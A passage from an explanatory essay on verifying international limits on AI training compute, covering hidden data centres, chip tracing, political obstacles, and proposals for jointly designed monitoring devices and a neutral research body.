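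Hidden sites are already a problem. Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the problem from growing, but it would not find the chips that are already missing. Spreading training across many small sites would make the search harder.

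These objections are strongest against strict limits meant to last for decades. An agreement to slow the largest training runs for two or three years could still work despite some cheating, as long as the cheater could not catch up in that time.

Political will is a separate obstacle. Good verification makes an agreement safer for governments that already want one, but it does little to persuade those that don't. The best evidence again comes from nuclear arms control. An organisation in Vienna runs more than 300 monitoring stations for the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests, and its network detected all six of North Korea's tests. The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

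### Who should build the tools

A monitoring device is useless if one side suspects the other has rigged it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing would hardly accept the company's word about a device meant to monitor Chinese data centres, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a monitoring device from Huawei.

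Most proposals do not solve this problem. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that an independent body run the servers for locating chips, with certification from the US Commerce Department. The body would then be independent of Nvidia but answerable to the US government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that an American government AGI project include a unit to develop verification tools and work with other countries on standards. The unit could do useful research, but it would work for one of the parties its tools were meant to check. Even academic work has this problem to some degree, since none of the four power studies has an author at a Chinese institution.

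Joint design is more promising. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists worked together on a device to confirm what a sealed container held without revealing a warhead's design, although only Britain has nuclear weapons. For AI, American and Chinese engineers could agree on a simple public design and have a factory in a third country make many more devices than they needed. Each side would choose some at random to take apart, and inspectors would install the rest. Both governments would then rely on their own experts' examination instead of the manufacturer's reputation.

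A neutral research body would be well suited to much of this work. It could publish designs, pay outsiders to try to break them, and train inspectors from many countries. The early experiments need only a few chips, so the body would not have to compete with frontier laboratories for money or staff. It would need American and Chinese chips to test, as well as engineers from both countries, whose governments would have to let them take part. Switzerland or Singapore could host it, with some testing done elsewhere so that no host could secretly alter the results.

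The neutral body should not have the final say on whether a device is safe to use, because the United States and China would each want to certify the equipment themselves. If it asked them to defer to its judgment, it would probably lose them both. The body would also discover weaknesses in chips that a government could exploit. Its founding agreement would have to require it to report these to the manufacturer and all members at the same time, because secretly warning one side would end its neutrality.
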